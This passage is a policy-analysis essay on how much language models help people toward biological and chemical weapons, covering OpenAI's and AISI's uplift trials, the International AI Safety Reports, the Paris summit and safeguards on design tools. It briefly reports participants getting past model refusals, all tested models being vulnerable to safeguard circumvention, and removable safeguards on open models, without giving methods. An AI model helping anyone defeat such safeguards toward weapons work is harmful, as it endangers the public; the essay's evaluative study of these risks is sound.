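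OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger trial on 31 January. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people with at least one university-level course in biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and half also had GPT-4. Everyone worked individually on five written tasks, which covered the stages from the first idea to the release of an agent. Each task concerned a different agent, so that no participant would learn a complete method. Gryphon Scientific, the biosecurity consultancy, designed the tasks and marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

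| Group | Version of GPT-4 | Gain in accuracy (10-point scale) | Gain in completeness (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Research version that did not refuse | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | Standard version | 0.25 | 0.41 |

People with GPT-4 did not finish sooner or find the tasks easier. OpenAI's earlier testers had saved several hours on some questions, but they were doing different work. In two of the five tasks, GPT-4 brought the students up to the level of experts who had only the internet. The experts gained more from GPT-4 than the students did, possibly because the model helps skilled people most. But the two groups used different versions, and the students spent some of their time trying to get past refusals, so the trial can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the safeguards.

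OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", which was not statistically significant. Comparing two groups in many ways will probably produce a few differences due to chance, so OpenAI applied a standard correction that requires stronger evidence for each comparison. It acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only overall accuracy, with no correction.

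Critics objected to the correction, according to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and with good reason. The correction protects against false alarms, but OpenAI itself pointed out that missing a real effect is worse in a test for help with weapons. The phrase "at most" is also too confident because, as OpenAI admitted, a trial of 100 people could detect only very large effects.

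Walsh thought that both reports overstated their conclusions, because RAND had tested planning and OpenAI access to information, but neither had tested whether anyone could make a weapon. He also objected that OpenAI gave participants who missed an early step no credit for later ones, so a nearly complete answer could score as badly as an empty one. His complaint that OpenAI had used a single scenario was less fair, because its five tasks involved different agents and processes.

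The two results conflict less than their headlines suggested. OpenAI's experts gained 0.88 points on a 10-point scale, slightly less than the smallest effect RAND's exercise could have detected, which was one point on a 9-point scale, so an effect of that size could have been present in both studies. OpenAI suggested that its unrestricted model, larger sample and shorter tasks might also explain the difference. More broadly, Walsh argued that a company testing its own model has a conflict of interest, while an outside body may not have access to a version without safeguards.

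### The interim judgement

In May 2024, Bengio and colleagues described the evidence on uplift as "mixed". They wrote that AI for biological uses did not present a clear current threat, and that future threats were "hard to assess and rule out". The few available studies gave no clear evidence that current systems helped people obtain pathogens more than the internet did. Bengio and colleagues gave no probabilities, and described both routes to harm, through novices and through experts, as speculative.

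This was a fair summary of the two trials, but a minister reading it quickly could be too reassured. Two small studies that found no clear effect are weak evidence that there was none. The report warned of this in a footnote, which questioned whether statistical significance was a good measure of a model's risk and added that it was hard to say how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

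The interim edition's two pages on "dual use science" cover mostly the same topics as the UK's discussion paper of October 2023. The interim edition has better evidence than the UK paper on access to information, but none on hands-on laboratory work, because no study had tested whether a model helped people do it. It also notes that nobody had investigated whether general-purpose AI could strengthen defences.

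The interim report did not assess chemical, radiological or nuclear risks because of "insufficient scientific work". The organisers presented it at the Seoul summit, where ministers named chemical weapons alongside biological ones, although their own expert review had not assessed the chemical risk.

### o1 and the expert ratings

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. It is a language model that reasons at length before it answers, and it did much better than earlier models on tests of science. Bengio and colleagues took several results from OpenAI's account of the model:

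- Expert judges preferred o1's plans for producing a biological threat to plans by people with doctorates 72% of the time. The plans contained some details that the judges could not find online.
- Judges preferred its laboratory instructions to those written by people with doctorates 80% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4.
- Its accuracy at finding errors in laboratory plans rose from 57% to 73%.
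- On questions about releasing a biological weapon, its accuracy was 80%, against 15% for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May.

OpenAI concluded that its o1 models could meaningfully help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. It raised the models' biological risk rating from "low" to "medium", which still allowed release.

These scores are impressive, but they do not measure uplift, because the judges compared a document written by a model with one written by a person, rather than comparing people who had the model with people who did not. A model can write better plans than experts without helping them plan much better. GPT-4 scored 55%, meaning that judges slightly preferred its laboratory instructions to the experts' own, yet OpenAI's trial had found only small and uncertain gains when people used it.

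A preference also doesn't show that either plan would work. Bengio and colleagues reported that o1 often left out crucial safety information, such as a warning that an experiment would produce something explosive, which could cause a serious accident. OpenAI did not assess how useful the models were to novices, the people at the centre of most of the public warnings. Details of some of the tests, on production and delivery, were not available, and Bengio and colleagues said it was unclear how well these tests captured the practical difficulties.

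### What changed in January 2025

The section on weapons grew from about two pages in the interim report to nine in the first full edition, which replaced "dual use science" in the section's title with "Biological and chemical attacks".

| Subject | Interim edition, May 2024 | Full edition, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement | No "clear current threat" from AI for biological uses | "Growing evidence" that AI lowers "some barriers" to weapons for novices and experts |
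| Written plans | No clear evidence of an advantage over the internet | New models can surpass plans by experts with doctorates; practical value to novices "remains uncertain" |
| Laboratory work | No study had tested uplift | Still no published test of novices working with a model's help |
| Chemical weapons | Not assessed | Assessed together with biological weapons |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Not assessed | Lower risk of wider access, because the materials are hard to get |
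| Near future | Threats "hard to assess and rule out" | "Increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks" |

The International AI Safety Report based its new judgement on language models mainly on o1. It still accepted the earlier finding that plans made with pre-o1 models were not significantly better than plans made with the internet alone. OpenAI's tests of its own new model therefore did much to change an assessment by 96 experts. This reliance was partly unavoidable, since OpenAI had access to its models before anyone else, but the report's summary could have stated more plainly how few sources supported the change.

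The new judgement is weakest on novices. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the summary that AI was lowering barriers for both novices and experts, but in the next sentence they wrote that its practical use to novices remained uncertain. Later in the section, they wrote that novices in tests made plans faster with a language model than with the internet alone. They cited one source for this and did not mention that OpenAI's trial had found no time savings. The evidence on experts was stronger, though it too concerned written work.

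The International AI Safety Report was more cautious about the later steps. It said that a novice with a good plan might still be unable to carry it out, because weapons work continued to require expertise, materials and physical skill. Some state programmes had failed at mass production and delivery. The report cited studies suggesting that laboratory robots could capture some tacit knowledge, such as fine movements that people learn over years of practice. One automated laboratory had completed 20 rounds of design improvement in two months, which would have taken people six to twelve months. But nobody had systematically tested such robots on the skills that weapons work requires, and full automation was still prone to breakdowns.

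Anthropic and OpenAI used the same kind of reasoning as in the last row of the table when they took their precautions later in 2025.

### Design tools move inside the definition

In May 2024 Bengio and colleagues classed biological design tools as "narrow" AI, which was outside the report's formal scope. They discussed the tools anyway because language models could operate them and because the tools could raise the maximum harm an expert could cause. They judged that the tools still required specialist skill, that their designs needed extensive laboratory checks, and that few people had yet connected the tools to language models.

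By January the International AI Safety Report counted many of these tools as general-purpose AI, because a model trained on scientific data can be general within its field. Researchers had adapted AlphaFold2, for example, to many tasks beyond its original one. In 2023 the UK had used AlphaFold as its standard example of a system that was not frontier AI. The report acknowledged that specialists disagree about which models count as general-purpose.

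The new definition complicates any comparison between the editions. Some of the "growing evidence" about general-purpose AI in the January edition comes from a class of tool that the May edition had put in a separate category. The tools had also improved. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, correctly predicted how proteins bind to small molecules in 90% of cases, against 42% for the previous best method. Such predictions are useful for designing medicines and might also help in designing toxins. EVEscape identified 66% of the coronavirus variants that later became dominant, compared with 17% for earlier models. Its predictions could help vaccine makers prepare, or help someone design a virus that evades immunity.

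None of these scores shows that anyone could design a working weapon. Testing this directly would mean making the designs and trying them out, which is expensive, could release something dangerous, and may conflict with the weapons conventions. More spending on evaluation won't solve this problem, so governments will have to judge the most dangerous designs from indirect evidence.

Safeguards for design tools were also less developed than those for chatbots. A company can train a chatbot to refuse questions about weapons, but a dangerous protein may closely resemble a useful drug, and no simple filter can tell them apart. Some developers had left data on pathogens out of their models' training or had restricted access to the tools. However, other researchers had sometimes added such data back to open models for beneficial purposes. The report was more positive about the screening of DNA orders,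 Sandbrink's preferred safeguard. In one study, some screening software missed a large share of hazardous sequences that AI tools had redesigned, but updated systems caught about 97% of them.

### Disagreement among the experts

Both editions say the contributors continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major". The interim edition has a closing section for differing views. The full edition instead reports disagreement within the text, usually with phrases such as "some experts believe". This is honest but not very informative. When the full edition says that some experts think engineered diseases could be far worse than natural ones, for example, a reader can't tell whether that means three people or most of the field.

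The two editions were more precise about why the evidence could not settle the arguments. Studies defined a novice differently, for example as a member of the public or a biology graduate, and some gave no definition. There were few standard tests. Companies and governments kept important results confidential, partly to avoid revealing promising routes to a weapon. Most studies also examined one ability at a time, so they did not show how much the risk of an actual attack had changed.

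Other specialists reached firmer conclusions on the same questions, in both directions, though not in reply to the Safety Report. MITRE (2024), an American non-profit that does research for the US government, wrote in October 2024 that most people who tried to use AI in biotechnology would lack the necessary tacit knowledge, materials and equipment. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. RAND published their paper and, the year before, the much more reassuring results of the red-team exercise.

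The January edition agreed with MITRE that expertise and resources were still necessary, and with Brent and McKelvey that the models' advice had become much better. This was reasonable on the evidence available in December 2024, except that the edition's summary made stronger claims about novices than its sources did.

The experts finished writing the report on 5 December, and OpenAI announced early results for its next reasoning model, o3, before it was published. Bengio added a note asking readers to remember that AI had gained capabilities since the experts assessed the risks. He noted that progress in science and programming had previously brought more evidence of biological and cyber risk, but said no information yet confirmed or ruled out major new dangers from o3. In June 2025 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected some of o3's successors to reach the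 company's "high" level for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025).

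## Paris, February 2025: the loss of emphasis on weapons risk

Bengio and his colleagues published the first full Safety Report on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit opened. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission endorsed the summit's statement, which mentions neither the report nor biological or chemical weapons. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, and only the UK explained its decision.

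### From safety to action

France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit by July 2024, two months after Seoul. That month the podcast Washington AI Network (2024) interviewed Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for AI. The host called it a safety summit, then gave the title the French preferred. Bouverot thought the word "safety" tended to make people concentrate on the risks, according to Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action*. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *France's AI Action Summit*, took "action" to mean adopting AI.

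The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists five themes for the summit: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers promised work on "identifying and controlling the serious risks that could result from malicious use". They also planned to review companies' existing safety commitments, including the frameworks due by the summit.

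The organisers singled out two dangers under this theme, cyber-attacks and the manipulation of information, although "serious risks" from "malicious use" could also include a biological weapon. Their one practical exercise was a half-day rehearsal of cyber crises for 250 to 300 AI developers and security specialists. Misuse had been one of the two main subjects at Bletchley, but in Paris it was part of one theme in five, and weapons had no separate place within that theme.

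### The French case

The organisers complained mainly that international work on AI left out most of the world. They counted seven countries that took part in all the major initiatives and 119 that took part in none. They consulted widely before the Paris summit and invited almost 100 countries, along with more than a thousand people from companies and civil society. A government with no AI industry and little computing power may reasonably care more about access to the technology than about whether a chatbot could help a terrorist make a biological or chemical weapon.

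The organisers also wanted to discuss things that were already happening. The AI Action Summit press kit cites a forecast that the AI sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023. It also describes a market concentrated in a few private companies, and changes to jobs that governments had hardly begun to measure. The organisers proposed a large public-interest project to share data, training and open models with countries that lacked them.

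Bouverot thought that Bletchley had taken place amid great excitement about generative AI, and that the discussion had since moved on. She saw no evidence yet that an AI system might escape human control. In her introduction to the press kit, she wrote of "a shift from science fiction to reality". Banners in the main hall of the Grand Palais promoted "Science, not Science Fiction", according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by RUSI, a London defence think tank.

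Bouverot had co-chaired a government commission on AI. According to *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, the commission's report largely dismissed the risks from advanced models as hype. The commission also suggested that people were using these risks to justify barriers to entry, which would leave AI in the hands of the companies that already dominated it, most of them American. Pouget saw the French emphasis on openness as at least partly a response to American and British attempts to treat AI as a security matter.

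France also had something to gain from this view, because its best-known AI companies, Mistral and Hugging Face, depend on open models. A government that wants them to grow has a reason to resist the claim that open models could help someone make a weapon. The French argument still has merit, since large companies often do benefit from rules that small ones can't afford to follow. But it is a better argument against licences for every developer than against a capability threshold for biological weapons, which would mostly affect whoever had the most capable models.

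The charge of science fiction is also less persuasive for weapons than for loss of control. The British civil society letter of 2023 had not made this distinction either. Bouverot said France wanted to work from whatever level of scientific consensus existed. The Safety Report was the closest thing to a consensus, and it took the risk of biological and chemical attacks seriously.

Broadening the summit's agenda also made it unclear who would take up extreme risks, the subject it had dropped. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* points out that the UN, the OECD, the G20 and others were already working on AI's wider effects on society, and that Bletchley had complemented them by concentrating on extreme risks. British officials had given the same reason in 2023 for their narrow agenda.

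### What the statement contains

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has six numbered paragraphs. The table shows what they include about the issues raised at the earlier summits.

| Subject | In the Paris statement |
|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | Nothing |
| Biotechnology | Nothing |
| Misuse, or severe or catastrophic risk | Nothing |
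| Thresholds | Nothing |
| Specific risks from AI | Risks to "information integrity" |
| The Safety Report | Nothing, though participants reaffirm plans for a separate UN scientific panel |
| Bletchley and Seoul | Praise for their role in cooperation on safety |
| Companies' promises | "We note the voluntary commitments launched there" |
| International law | Humanitarian law and human rights law, but not the weapons conventions |

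The word "risks" appears once in the Paris statement, in the sentence on information integrity. "Safety" appears several times, mostly in general terms or in the name of the Bletchley summit, and "security" does not appear. Ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals for shared thresholds ready by the Paris meeting, but the statement does not mention thresholds.

A footnote limits the AI Action Summit statement to civil uses of AI. This would explain why the signatories left out governments' own weapons programmes, but not why they left out terrorists, because someone who asks a commercial chatbot for help with a pathogen is misusing a civil system. According to the footnote, previous summits had taken the same approach, yet the ministers at Seoul had named chemical and biological weapons.

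The signatories took a position on open models, which the governments at Bletchley had avoided doing. They described their work on "solutions" as focusing on open models, in compliance with each country's rules. Unlike one of the Bletchley roundtable summaries, the Paris text has no warning about the dangers of such models.

Another text from the summit, the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI Enabled Weapon Systems, is about weapons. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2025), told a security forum later that month that 27 countries had endorsed the declaration, which recalls their commitments under international humanitarian law. *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, from the Dutch research centre HCSS, lists it separately from the main statement. The declaration concerns whether people stay in control when armed forces build AI into their weapons.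 It does not cover the use of AI to make a pathogen or a nerve agent, so it does not fill the gap in the main statement.

### Who signed

The copy of the statement that Canada's Prime Minister published lists all 60 signatories. The first list, which the Élysée released on 11 February, has 57 countries because it lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. It also includes organisations such as the UN, the OECD, Hugging Face and a European consumer group.

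All 27 EU members are on both lists. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), they had voted to endorse the text by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. The statement was therefore close to final before most leaders arrived, and the speeches of 11 February are very unlikely to have shaped it.

More than twice as many countries signed the Paris statement as had joined the ministers' statement at Seoul. China signed after staying out of the Seoul statement, while Saudi Arabia, which had joined at Seoul, is not on the Paris list. China's signature was a success by the organisers' standard of inclusiveness. But the statement committed its signatories to almost nothing on the dangers that had brought governments together at Bletchley.

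### The American refusal

The Law Gazette, a British magazine for solicitors, wrote that the US government had not explained its refusal and that the two countries had refused "apparently for contrary reasons". The best available evidence of the US government's reasons is the speech that Vice-President J. D. Vance gave on 11 February, three weeks after the Trump administration took office.

Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not about AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he made four main points:

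- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off.
- AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool of censorship.
- The administration would pursue growth that favoured workers.

Vance complained about European rules on online content and privacy, and said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He also suggested that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should consider whether the rules would protect the public or the company. The French commission had made nearly the same argument, though France drew a different conclusion. Macron gave his closing address after Vance had left. He also wanted less red tape but, according to the German broadcaster DW,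 thought that trustworthy AI still needed regulation.

The dangers Vance described came chiefly from rival states. He said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to stop adversaries from acquiring capabilities "that threaten all of our people", which could include help with a weapon. But he proposed to do this by protecting American models and chips from theft and misuse, whereas the Seoul ministers had worried about what a terrorist might do with a model openly on sale.

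Reports at the time suggested that Washington disliked the statement's wording, including its references to "sustainable and inclusive" AI (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, 2025). This fits the speech. No available evidence indicates that the United States refused to sign because the text neglected biological weapons.

### The British refusal

Downing Street said that it had declined to sign because the statement did not offer enough "practical clarity" on global governance or sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security and the challenge that AI poses to it. Twycross (2025), a minister, gave the same reasons in almost the same words five months later, in reply to a fellow peer's question. She added that Britain had agreed with much of the text.

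Neither Downing Street nor Twycross said which questions they meant. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC, for *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, that he found it difficult to identify anything in the statement that the government disagreed with. He was right about the text, but the government was complaining about what the text left out, and on national security that complaint is accurate. Weapons would be an obvious example of a harder question, although cyber-attacks or hostile states would fit equally well.

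Britain had already accepted a declaration at Bletchley that did not name biological or chemical weapons. That declaration did refer to biotechnology, misuse and catastrophic harm, but the Paris statement mentioned none of the three.

Since both governments refused to sign on the same day, journalists asked whether Britain was following the United States. "This isn't about the US," a Downing Street spokesman told reporters, as quoted by LBC. The denial proves little, because a government would probably say that in either case. Britain's signing of separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit is better evidence, since a government that shared the reported American dislike of "sustainable" AI would have been unlikely to sign the first. A wish to avoid a quarrel with the new American administration may still have played some part, but nothing on the public record shows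 that it did.

Refusing to sign also drew criticism from the fact-checking charity Full Fact, which said the same day, in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), that the decision damaged the credibility of Britain, the founder of the summit series. The government considered the text too weak on security but did not publish the wording it would have preferred, so it is unclear whether it had asked France to mention weapons.

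### The Safety Report in Paris, and the reactions

The organisers had scheduled the Safety Report for discussion under the theme of trust, according to *AI Action Summit*, an encyclopaedia article. In the press kit they acknowledged that Bletchley had begun the effort to build a scientific consensus on AI. The signatories of the summit statement did not mention the report, though they did mention the International Energy Agency's planned observatory on AI and energy. RUSI judged that the summit had "sidelined" the scientists who produced the report.

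On a panel in Paris with a former Chinese ambassador to London, Bengio said that open-source AI left the technology wide open to misuse by criminals, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. He conceded that safety problems were easier to find in DeepSeek's open model than in ChatGPT. After the summit he wrote that it had missed an opportunity to take the risks of advanced AI seriously. He objected to the summit's priorities rather than its wider agenda, since he had said beforehand that he fully supported the French effort to spread AI's benefits to poorer countries.

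Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called the summit a "missed opportunity". In a statement on 11 February he wrote that international discussions had to deal more fully with security risks, such as non-state actors misusing AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The campaigners who wrote to Sunak in 2023 had also called Bletchley a "missed opportunity", but for the opposite reason. Amodei sells one of the models in question, and the French commission would have pointed out that companies like his can live with strict rules more easily than smaller rivals can. But his concern was not only for show, because about three months later Anthropic released a model for which it could no longer rule out significant help with such weapons.

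Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on the dangers of AI, told the Guardian that the promising work of Bletchley had been partly undone. "Asteroid denial is back in full swing," he said in *'Engine of inequality'*, comparing the mood to a film in which people refuse to believe in an approaching meteor. The comparison fits only a danger that is plainly visible, and in February 2025 the evidence on AI and biological weapons still came mainly from written tests.

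Others were glad to see the subject go. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* argues that "AI safety" had always implied a fear of human extinction, and that politicians adopted the term because they were embarrassed by that fear but afraid to dismiss it. The article accepts that models pose real risks to national security, which politicians had used the same term to discuss. On this view, governments could drop the term and keep working on weapons risk. Britain soon attempted something close to this, although the statement's signatories had dropped both.

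### AISI becomes the AI Security Institute

On 14 February, three days after the summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gives examples of the risks the institute would focus on. The development of chemical and biological weapons comes first, ahead of cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

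Sunak, a Conservative, had begun his list with the same weapons in October 2023. Kyle belonged to the Labour government that replaced Sunak's, so the concern had continued after both a change of governing party and the Paris summit. Kyle repeated the example in a written statement to Parliament and a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, both dated 24 February.

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle reported that in 2024 AI models had, for the first time in the institute's tests, performed at the level of people with doctorates on sets of chemistry and biology questions. He also said that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attempts to get round its safeguards. Neither result measures uplift, but together they give less reason for reassurance, because a model's refusals offer less protection if a determined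 user can get round them.

Kyle also cited the Safety Report in the speech, the letter and the statement to Parliament, but he used it to warn that risks might come from the models themselves and not only from people who misuse them. He didn't mention its finding on biological and chemical weapons, which would have supported the first item on his list.

It is less clear how much the institute changed. "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," Kyle said in the press release. He said in his written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". He ruled out work by the institute on bias and freedom of speech, which he said other parts of his department were handling. Matt Clifford, one of the organisers of the Bletchley summit, had told MPs in 2023 that bias was a safety risk, so ministers had at least narrowed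 what they meant by "safety".

Some observers took the new name to mean the opposite of what Kyle intended. Richards, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, praised Vance for moving the conversation from safety to opportunity and cited the British renaming as evidence that other countries were doing the same. Kyle had encouraged this reading a little by promising that the institute's tests were "not a barrier to market access". That day the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. But the list of priorities began with chemical and biological weapons, so the renaming is poor evidence that Britain had stopped worrying about them.

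The order of a list in a press release is also weak evidence, and the institute's partnerships are more informative. In his letter to the committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute's staff worked closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, to assess what advanced AI could contribute to dual-use science. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. However, the only new team he announced was for criminal misuse, and its first subject was AI-generated images of child abuse.

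The AI Security Institute has since become part of the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government. Its research agenda still lists chemical and biological risks among the most serious it studies, but the institute says it cannot publish all its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. Kyle had similarly said in Munich that Britain would share the results of its tests on foreign and open models with its allies but could not discuss them in public.

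## The International AI Safety Report: the 2025 updates and the 2026 edition

The governments that signed the Paris statement did not mention the Safety Report in it, but Bengio's team kept working on the report. The first full edition had gone out of date quickly, because OpenAI announced o3 after the experts had finished writing. In October 2025 the team began publishing short "key updates" between editions. The report's leaders explained why in an article for the AI news site Transformer, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The team published a second update in November and the second full edition on 3 February 2026.

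Over that year, the International AI Safety Report became more certain about models' knowledge of biology and chemistry, but not much more certain about what a person could do with a model's help.

### The judgement in each document

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* that AI systems "could soon" help users develop biological weapons, according to preliminary evaluations. They called the evidence "limited and contested", since many studies had no peer review or independent replication, and experts still disagreed about whether current systems would substantially help a realistic attacker. In the same chapter's summary box, they made the stronger claim that AI capabilities "are uplifting" biological threats, which the passage on biology does not support.

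The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that general-purpose systems can provide detailed information relevant to developing biological and chemical weapons. But it describes "substantial uncertainty" about how far this raises the risk, and calls the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed".

| | January 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | "Growing evidence" that AI lowers some barriers for novices and experts | AI "could soon" help users develop biological weapons | AI can supply relevant information and expert-level laboratory instructions |
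| Confidence | Practical value to novices uncertain | Evidence "limited and contested" | "Substantial uncertainty" about the effect on risk |
| Main new evidence | OpenAI's tests of o1 | A virology test; companies' tests of newer models | More tests of knowledge; an uplift study by Anthropic; surveys of design tools |
| Companies' precautions | None of this kind yet | Reported for three companies | Among the year's key developments |

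The interim edition of May 2024 had also called the evidence on uplift "mixed", when it consisted mainly of two small trials with no clear effect. By 2026, Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 4 had found that people using models without the relevant safeguards did substantially better on "proxy tasks" than people with only the internet. These tasks are harmless stand-ins for the steps in acquiring a biological weapon. The 2026 edition cited the same report for its claim that novices find and make sense of information faster with a model. The January 2025 edition had relied heavily on OpenAI's tests of o1, so this was the second time that a company's study of its own product did much to shape the judgement.

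The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report explained why independent evidence is scarce. A researcher who measures how much a model helps with a real weapon may break national security law or the weapons conventions, and publishing the result could help an attacker. Researchers had also paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones, although the report covered both in one section.

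*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, appeared on the same day as the new edition and described "a fundamental shift" in AI's relationship with biological research. That description is reasonable for research, where AI agents had begun to run specialised tools and laboratory equipment, but the evidence on weapons had changed much less.

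### Why companies add safeguards when they cannot rule out harm

In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) concentrated on safeguards. They wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had strengthened theirs because tests "could not rule out" that new models could help someone make biological weapons. This describes Anthropic and OpenAI well, but Google DeepMind's case was slightly different because it had concluded that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think knew enough about weapons-related subjects to count as an early warning.

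The companies' reasoning depends on what a written test can show. A model that fails questions about laboratory work is unlikely to be much use to a would-be attacker, so a low score is reassuring, provided the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. A high score means the model may be a real help, but its users may still fail because they lack skill or materials. Only a trial with people could settle the question, and the company has to decide about release before anyone has run one.

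Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model would give serious help with a weapon. If safeguards would prevent the harm, they are worth adding whenever that harm would be more than 20 times their cost. A weapon that could kill thousands of people easily meets that condition. The company therefore has reason to add safeguards even though it thinks the model is 95% likely to give no serious help, because the decision depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is.

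The precautions are somewhat informative, because safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate users. But a company may not mind being known for building formidable models, and the precautions don't measure uplift.

The 2026 edition gives the precautions a prominent place in both the executive summary and the list of key developments. A minister who read only those pages could take the precautions as separate evidence that the danger had grown. But the precautions rest largely on the same company tests that the report cites elsewhere, so treating the two as independent counts some of the evidence twice.

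Safeguards had improved. The AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get round the newer one's safeguards for some kinds of malicious request. It still found weaknesses in every system it tested. Open models are a bigger problem, because users can remove their safeguards. In the second update, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Even if a company protects its best model, people may therefore be able to download a comparable one within months.

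### Models against virologists

The most frequently cited new result came from the Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025. The researchers behind it came from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC, according to the OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025). They designed it to test practical knowledge that people usually pick up at the bench, such as how to work out why an experiment failed. The trade site eWeek reported that the test had 322 questions, some of which depended on images.

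Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas, according to TIME's *New Lab Partner*, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%. The Safety Report's October update and 2026 edition both described this result as o3 outperforming 94% of the experts.

Both descriptions are accurate, but "better than 94% of experts" may lead readers to think that o3 is nearly always right. The model got more than half of these deliberately difficult questions wrong. A virologist might notice a bad answer before acting on it, but a beginner probably would not.

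Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, one of the researchers, told TIME that the results made him a "little nervous", because almost anyone could now consult an AI expert in virology. The test is evidence that the expertise is available, but it did not measure whether a beginner could use it.

### AISI's results

AISI, which had access to models that most academics did not, published its first public overview of its findings in December 2025. It gave models more than 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry. Experts, most with doctorates, averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In biology, models scored about 40% below the experts in 2022, and by 2025 the best scored about 60% above them. If these differences are relative to the experts' score, the best models answered roughly 61% of the biology questions correctly.

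Testers also asked models to write laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. An AI judge marked the protocols out of ten, and a score below five meant something essential was missing. Models first produced workable protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some of them worked. The best models were up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting.

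AISI also found that non-experts who used a model to write a protocol for a virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9), compared with people who had only the internet. In terms of probability, if a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, for example, just over half of the AI group would have. That would be a large effect, and much clearer than anything in the 2024 trials, but the task only required a written protocol.

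AISI's claim about physical lab work is harder to assess. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help. (A wet lab is one where people handle real cells and chemicals.) The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* went further, saying that models were helping non-experts with work previously out of their reach. To support this stronger claim, AISI would have to show how often similar novices succeed without a model. AISI said it hoped to release more of this laboratory research later, so for now outsiders have to take the claim partly on trust.

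### Few safeguards on biological design tools

AISI mostly tested language models, which a handful of companies control. For biological design tools, the 2026 International AI Safety Report draws on two surveys. In one, researchers judged that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, based on their capabilities and how easily people could get them. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so about one in seven of the highest-performing tools was both open source and rated high for misuse potential. The underlying counts may be small, since eight tools out of 13 would give 61.5%.

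In the other survey, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguard. Many such tools have little potential for harm and need none, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. The share of dangerous tools that lack safeguards would be more useful, but neither percentage measures it.

The tools had also become more capable. Researchers used a model trained on biological data to design the whole genome of a substantially altered virus that infects bacteria, not people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the first generative design on that scale. Developers were adding chat interfaces that let less expert users operate design software, but there was little research on how much difference this made.

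### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

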